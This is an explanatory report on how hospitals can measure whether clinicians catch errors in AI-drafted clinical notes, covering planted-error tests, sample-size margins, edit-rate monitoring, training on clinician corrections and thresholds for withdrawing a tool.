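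Opponents feared that the bill would also protect bad decisions. The California Hospital Association objected that it would have prevented hospitals from taking action against a worker even when a patient was harmed. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) reported a similar concern that an early version might shield employees from professional accountability. Legislators then limited the ban to retaliation based "solely" on an override or on reliance, and added that workers must still meet the standard of care. But an employer can nearly always cite another reason for disciplining someone. The governor called the "solely based on" test impractical and said that the state's labor commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge clinical care.

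### Whether clinician review can be the final safeguard

Toro-Tobon and colleagues write that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI output before it takes effect. This review helps because a clinician can see that the patient looks unwell, remember agreeing with the patient on a lower dose, or respond to errors that nobody anticipated during testing. It also lets hospitals start using helpful tools before developers have made them nearly perfect.

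The BMJ article argues that this makes clinicians ultimately responsible for systems they can't reliably check. Clinicians already have little time or attention to spare, and many of the systems are too opaque for them to see how an output was produced. The argument fits the evidence that clinicians miss many errors when they review AI output. The legislator who wrote AB 1979 cites Jabbour and colleagues' finding that a biased model made clinicians less accurate. She warns that a human in the loop is "not a panacea", but her bill relies mainly on the clinician's judgement.

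Clinician review is still worth having, provided that regulators don't overestimate it. If 5% of an AI tool's outputs contain an error and clinicians catch 80% of those errors, 1% of outputs reach patients with an error. If clinicians catch only 40% on a busy day, 3% of outputs do. A regulator that approves the tool because 1% is acceptable should ask for evidence that clinicians catch 80% of errors at their normal workload. Without that evidence, it should require a more accurate tool or a second safeguard, such as a pharmacist who checks every chemotherapy dose against the original order.

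## Testing with planted errors and monitoring after release

A hospital can estimate what share of a tool's errors its clinicians catch by planting known mistakes in the output and counting how many they miss. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) recommends such tests for language models because fluent writing makes it hard to tell whether the content is correct. Once the tool is in daily use, the hospital has far more data, but it no longer knows which drafts are wrong.

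### Setting up the test

Planted errors should resemble ones that the tool really makes and that could hurt someone. Yazdany, who directs AI monitoring at the University of California, San Francisco, describes a scribe that wrote "Continue tacrolimus" after a visit that ended with a clear decision to stop that immune-suppressing drug because of serious side effects.

Some of the planted errors should be omissions. In Taylor and colleagues' pilot, seven of the 23 problems that physicians rated most serious were omissions, so a hospital might use omissions for about a third of its serious planted errors. The draft should read smoothly without the missing fact, since a visible gap would alert the clinician. Including a few trivial errors would also show whether clinicians are fixing typing mistakes while missing wrong doses.

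The rate of planted errors should be close to the real error rate, which makes the test long. If 5% of drafts contain an error, a clinician has to review 80 drafts to see four errors, which takes 80 minutes at a minute per draft. At 1%, seeing four errors takes 400 drafts and nearly seven hours.

Scribes are even harder to test, because a doctor can't check a note against a conversation she hasn't heard. She has to see an actor playing the patient, or at least watch a recording, before she reviews each draft. Eighty ten-minute consultations would take more than 13 hours, so most tests of scribes will have to plant fewer errors per clinician or use a higher error rate than in practice.

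During the test, clinicians should have only as much time as they do on a normal day. If they usually finish their notes in the evening, the test should include a similar delay so that their memory of the visit fades.

The hospital should compare at least two interfaces, such as the current one and one that prints the recorded words beside each dose. Half the clinicians should start with each. Every planted error should appear in both interfaces, so that neither looks better only because its errors were easier to catch, but no clinician should see the same error twice.

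For every draft, the researchers should record the time taken, whether the clinician noticed any planted error, whether she fixed it, and whether she changed anything that was already correct. Wrong changes matter because most drafts are right. With 20 clinicians and 80 drafts each, only 80 of the 1,600 drafts contain a planted error. If a new interface helps clinicians fix 15 more of those errors but leads them to introduce errors into 1% of the other 1,520 drafts, it adds about as many errors as it removes.

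A sandbox, a test version of the software kept apart from live records, lets the hospital do all this without risk to patients. Gleason, Kidu and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI*, built one at Johns Hopkins and ran it on 6,941 real patient messages. They found faults in the AI's replies, such as long, generic drafts that didn't address the patient's concern, but they didn't measure the replies' accuracy.

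Their experience also shows how a sandbox can distort a test. The software that removed patients' identities sometimes removed drug names too, and a doctor can't catch a wrong drug if its name is blanked out. The software also missed about 5% of the identifying details in a sample, so the team still had to treat every message as confidential. People who tried the sandbox asked for more information about each patient to help them judge the AI's output.

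### Noticing an error and fixing it

A designer can't learn what to improve from a test that counts only fixed errors. Such a test would score the ophthalmologist who noticed "1 week" and decided to leave it the same as a doctor who never saw it. It would also credit a doctor who deleted a paragraph because it was too long and happened to remove a wrong dose.

The invented results below show why the difference matters. Each design has 80 planted errors.

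| | Current design | Recorded words beside each dose | Quicker editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors noticed | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Errors fixed | 30 | 45 | 38 |
| Share of noticed errors fixed | 75% | 75% | 95% |

Both new designs lead to more fixed errors. Showing the recorded words helps clinicians notice errors, and quicker editing helps them fix the ones they notice. Combining the two changes could lead to about 57 fixed errors (95% of 60), but a designer who knew only how many errors clinicians fixed with each design might choose the recorded words alone.

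It is hard to find out what a clinician noticed without changing how she works. Researchers can go through the signed drafts with her afterwards and ask what she doubted, but once they point out an error, she may wrongly believe she had spotted it. They can ask a separate group to mark errors without fixing them, but people asked to look for errors will probably look harder than usual. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking whether people click on sources. In a clinical test, a doctor who opened the transcript at the right place and then left the wrong dose unchanged may have misread the evidence or decided the error didn't matter. Researchers could find out which in a short interview.

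### How many clinicians a test needs

Suppose 20 clinicians each review four drafts with planted errors, which gives 80 chances to catch one. If they catch half, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 80) ≈ 0.11,

or about 11 percentage points either way.

This formula assumes that the 80 results are independent, but they may not be, because a careful clinician may catch all four planted errors and a hurried one may miss all four. To allow for this, statisticians divide the number of results by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of planted errors per clinician and r is the correlation between results from the same clinician. If r is 0.2, the divisor is 1.6, so the 80 results are worth only 50 independent ones and the margin of error grows to about 14 points.

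With the same 80 chances, it is better to have more clinicians than more errors per clinician.

| Clinicians | Errors each | Equivalent independent results | Margin at a 50% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 33 | ±17 points |
| 20 | 4 | 50 | ±14 points |
| 40 | 2 | 67 | ±12 points |

Comparing two interfaces takes more data. If a separate group of 20 clinicians tests each one, the margin of error on the difference is about 20 percentage points. If the same 20 clinicians use both, with four planted errors in each, the margin falls to about 14 points, provided careful clinicians are equally careful with both. Tests of this size can detect only large improvements. A hospital would need about 67 clinicians in each of two separate groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 50% to 65%.

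The choice of errors adds uncertainty that these margins don't include. If every clinician sees the same four errors, the result may depend more on those errors than on the interface. Drawing each clinician's four errors at random from a bank of 20 or more would reduce this problem.

### Why tests overstate vigilance

A test with many errors will probably make clinicians look more careful than they are in practice. At the error rate in Biro and colleagues' experiment (four drafts in 18), a doctor has a 99% chance of seeing at least one error in her first 20 drafts. The chance is 64% at a 5% error rate and only 18% at 1%. If she notices the first error, she has a good reason to read the remaining drafts more closely, which she would not have if she had seen only good drafts.

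People in a test may also be more careful because they know somebody is studying them, or less careful because no real patient will suffer if they miss something. On balance, a hospital should probably treat the catch rate from a test with many errors as the most it can expect in practice.

It is hard to predict how much lower the real detection rate will be, because it depends on how quickly clinicians relax when they see few errors. A hospital could roughly estimate the difference by testing one group at a 20% error rate and another at 5%, with the same planted errors in both.

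### What an edit rate hides

After release, a hospital can easily count how many drafts clinicians edit, but a higher edit rate does not necessarily mean that a clinic is checking more carefully. Suppose two clinics each receive 1,000 drafts, 50 of which contain a serious error.

| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts edited | 850 (85%) | 300 (30%) |
| Serious errors fixed | 20 (40%) | 45 (90%) |
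| Serious errors left in signed notes | 30 | 5 |

Doctors at clinic A edit almost three times as many drafts as doctors at clinic B but leave six times as many serious errors. They may spend their time turning paragraphs into lists, which was common in Guo and colleagues' study of edited notes. The doctors at clinic B may accept clumsy wording but always check the doses.

An edit to a draft doesn't show that the doctor fixed the error. Of the 20 doctors in Biro and colleagues' study, seven to nine sent each erroneous draft unedited, but 13 to 15 dealt with the errors inadequately, according to epocrates. If these figures refer to the same drafts, about six doctors edited each one without properly fixing the error.

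The rate at which clinicians override alerts and recommendations is just as hard to interpret. A low rate could mean the advice is good or that clinicians follow it blindly, and a high rate could mean the advice is bad or that they have stopped reading it. The reasons clinicians give for overriding can help distinguish between these explanations.

Logs are even less informative when the AI gives no warning. Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, hypothesize that a radiologist may search a scan less carefully because the software found nothing, and so miss a nodule. The incident report would record an ordinary human error, with no sign that the AI contributed. They haven't tested this, but a hospital can prepare for it at little expense by saving the AI's "no findings" results along with its warnings. Reviewers who investigate a missed cancer can then see whether the AI missed it too.

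### Editing time in 14 emergency departments

*The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) used logs to study an ambient scribe across 14 emergency departments in one US health system. Clinicians chose when to use it, so the researchers could compare 164 clinicians' AI-assisted notes with their ordinary ones.

Active editing took a median of about 19 minutes with the scribe and 18 without. The median difference within clinicians was ten seconds, with a 95% confidence interval from one minute less with the scribe to about a minute and a half more. Yet clinicians typed 722 fewer characters in each AI-assisted note, which should save more than three minutes by Kieras's figures.

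The researchers' definition of editing time may explain part of the discrepancy. They measured it from the first keystroke or click after an initial draft existed, which leaves out the time a clinician spends typing or dictating the first version of an ordinary note. A scribe should save the most time on that first version, so the result doesn't show that the scribe saved no time.

The definition is also a poor measure of checking. It excludes periods of more than a minute without keyboard or mouse activity, so some silent reading probably went uncounted. The researchers also dropped notes that contained text but had an editing time of zero, because they considered this implausible. Some of those notes may have been drafts that clinicians signed without editing, and a hospital concerned about safety would particularly want to examine them.

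Clinicians finished AI-assisted notes 3.4 hours earlier for admitted patients and 6.0 hours earlier for discharged ones. Finishing earlier could make notes more accurate, because the visit is still fresh in the clinician's mind, but it could also mean that some clinicians checked the notes less. The study didn't assess the notes' accuracy.

The logs are more convincing evidence of use. During the main study, which ended in June 2025, the typical user had the scribe draft 16% of her notes. By February and March 2026, 202 of 414 clinicians were active users, and 77% of those used it for more than 40% of their notes. Only 20 clinicians had stopped using it. This suggests most users thought the drafts were worth having. They also had many more drafts to check than a year earlier, so a catch rate measured at launch may no longer apply.

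### What to measure as well

An audit is the best addition to an edit rate. Reviewers compare a random sample of drafts and signed notes with the recordings. O'Kane and colleagues cite a finding that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A hospital needs both the draft and the signed version of each note to calculate a reduction like this.

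If reviewers audit 200 notes from each of the two clinics in the example, they can expect about ten serious errors in each set of drafts. Clinic A's doctors will have fixed about four of their ten, and clinic B's about nine. The sample is small, but it would probably be enough to rank the clinics correctly. It should include edited notes as well as unedited ones, because many of the errors left at clinic A could be in notes that doctors had changed for other reasons.

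Auditing 200 notes at ten minutes each would take about 33 hours, so a hospital might run an audit every few months and use signals that are quicker to collect in between.

One signal to monitor after release is how long a draft stays on the screen relative to its length. A doctor who signs a 160-word note after five seconds can't have read all of it. A long time is much weaker evidence that she read it, because she may have been on the telephone.

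The hospital can also look separately at edits to doses, allergies and diagnoses. Suppose audits show that 2% of drafts contain a wrong dose, and a doctor has signed 300 drafts without changing any doses. If her drafts are typical, about six of them should have contained a wrong dose. The chance that none did is about 0.2%, so she has almost certainly missed at least one. This is a much better reason to talk to her than a low overall edit rate.

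Because clinicians differ in specialty and writing habits, it makes more sense to compare each doctor's edits with her own past edits than with her colleagues'. Taylor and colleagues propose tracking how many notes physicians edit heavily or not at all, as an early sign that their vigilance has changed. If a doctor used to change 12% of the words and now changes 4%, she may be less vigilant or the drafts may have improved, so the drop should prompt an audit of her notes rather than a reprimand.

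Monitoring should continue after the doctor signs the note. In a letter titled *AI Scribe Safety*, Sorin and Klang (2026) point out that other clinicians copy and summarise signed notes, and other AI tools may use them as input. They want researchers to track errors into later notes, referrals and orders, and find out whether anyone corrected them and whether they affected care. A hospital could start with the errors its audits find. For example, if a wrong bisoprolol dose from March is still on the medication list in June, the pharmacist and the next doctor have probably missed it too.

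### Learning from corrections

Developers can train a model on clinicians' edits so that it makes fewer mistakes, but they may wrongly treat an unedited draft as correct. If clinic A sends back its 1,000 signed notes as examples of good notes, 30 of them will contain a serious error that a doctor has apparently approved.

These 30 errors are also the ones doctors found hardest to notice. A model trained on the signed notes will learn to avoid the errors doctors catch, but not the ones they overlook. The total number of errors could therefore fall while the remaining ones become harder to spot.

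Genuine corrections can also teach a model to make errors. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, analysed 30,000 visits in which clinicians had used a commercial scribe. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's input did not support. For example, a doctor might add a test result that arrived after the visit. The addition is correct, but a model trained to reproduce it may learn to invent test results.

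In one study, researchers used an AI model to simulate clinicians' edits to AI-written summaries of hospital stays, based on summaries that clinicians had written. They then trained three small language models on the edited versions. The models' summaries became more like the clinicians' but also contained more unsupported statements. One model's accuracy rating fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale. In a small check by nurse practitioners, the model's summary from before this training was better supported by the patient's records for eight of ten patients.

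Jeong and colleagues then removed the unsupported edits before training, which kept much of the improvement and mostly prevented the loss of accuracy. When the nurse practitioners checked the resulting summaries, they found them at least as well supported as the untrained model's for nine patients out of ten. However, the edits were simulated, and the automatic labels used to choose which ones to remove agreed with clinicians only about 78% of the time in one sample.

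This kind of filter undoes an unsupported edit by putting the draft's wording back, so it could also restore an error. Suppose a scribe mishears "two point five" as "five", and the doctor corrects the dose from memory. Nothing in the transcript supports her correction, so the filter could restore 5 mg and present it to the model as the right answer. It would be safer to leave the whole statement out of the training data.

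A developer can avoid most of these problems by treating an unedited draft as unconfirmed until someone has checked it against the recording. The audited notes are the obvious source of confirmed examples, but the developer should keep some out of training to test the next version.

### Planting errors in live work

A hospital could also plant errors in real work, where clinicians are under normal pressure and nearly all the drafts are genuine. Airport security software similarly adds images of fictitious weapons to X-rays of real bags. If 20 doctors each handle 100 drafts a week, and one of each doctor's 100 contains a planted error, the hospital collects 80 results in four weeks. The sandbox test produces the same number, but at a much less realistic error rate, and here nobody has to spend 13 hours in acted consultations.

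A planted error could hurt a patient. The software would have to reveal and remove it as soon as the doctor clicked "sign", before the note reached the record. Even then, the doctor might prescribe a wrong dose from the draft before signing, or a nurse might act on the unsigned draft. Relying on this safeguard would be reckless for errors such as a wrong chemotherapy dose or an omitted allergy. Planting only harmless errors would be safer, but it would be a poor test of how well doctors catch dangerous ones.

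Where possible, the hospital should test with cases that no patient's care depends on. It could put a fictional patient's message among a doctor's real ones, or an old scan with a known diagnosis in a radiologist's queue. The doctor can then miss the planted error without harming anyone, as long as the software keeps the case separate from real records and orders. This won't work for AI scribes, because the doctor knows which patients she has just seen. Test cases also take time away from real patients, so the hospital should use few of them and none in an emergency.

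Live planting also deceives the clinicians. They should agree to it in advance and know roughly how often it will happen, though not when. The hospital should promise not to use individual results for discipline. Otherwise, clinicians may focus on spotting the tests or refuse to take part. Clinicians who know that some drafts contain planted errors also have a new reason to check. That helps patients while the programme lasts, but makes the measured catch rate somewhat too high.

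### When to change or withdraw a tool

A hospital should decide before release which results would make it change or withdraw a tool. After a year of use, staff will depend on the tool and managers will have planned around the time it saves, so both will be tempted to explain bad results away.

The most useful limit is on the errors left in signed notes, because these depend on both the tool's mistakes and how well clinicians catch them. The natural baseline is the error rate in notes that clinicians write without AI. If 1% of those contain a serious error, the hospital might require that no more than 1% of AI-assisted notes do. A stricter limit could do harm by forcing the hospital to abandon a tool that saves time and is as safe as writing notes without AI.

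Chance makes such a limit harder to apply. An audit of 200 signed notes will include, on average, two serious errors at a clinic with a 1% error rate and six at a clinic with a 3% rate, like clinic A.

| Rule for an audit of 200 notes | Chance of acting at a true rate of 1% | Chance of acting at a true rate of 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Act on 4 or more errors | 14% | 85% |
| Act on 6 or more errors | 2% | 56% |

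If the hospital waits for six errors, it will fail to act on a clinic like A almost half the time, but if it withdraws the tool after four, it will sometimes withdraw an acceptable one. It could instead start a second, larger audit after four errors and pause the tool at six while it investigates.

A hospital should act on some errors without waiting for an audit. If the scribe turns a decision to stop a drug into an instruction to continue it, and the error reaches a prescription, the hospital should switch off the link between notes and prescriptions that day. It can often keep the rest of the tool running, for example by letting the scribe draft the history of the illness while doctors write the medication plan themselves.

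The response should also depend on why errors are getting through. If the drafts have become worse, the developer has to fix the model or restore the previous version. If the drafts are as good as before but clinicians catch fewer of the errors, the hospital should look at the interface and the workload first. It should then repeat the planted-error test, and do so again after every major model update, because a new version may make mistakes that clinicians have not learned to look for.
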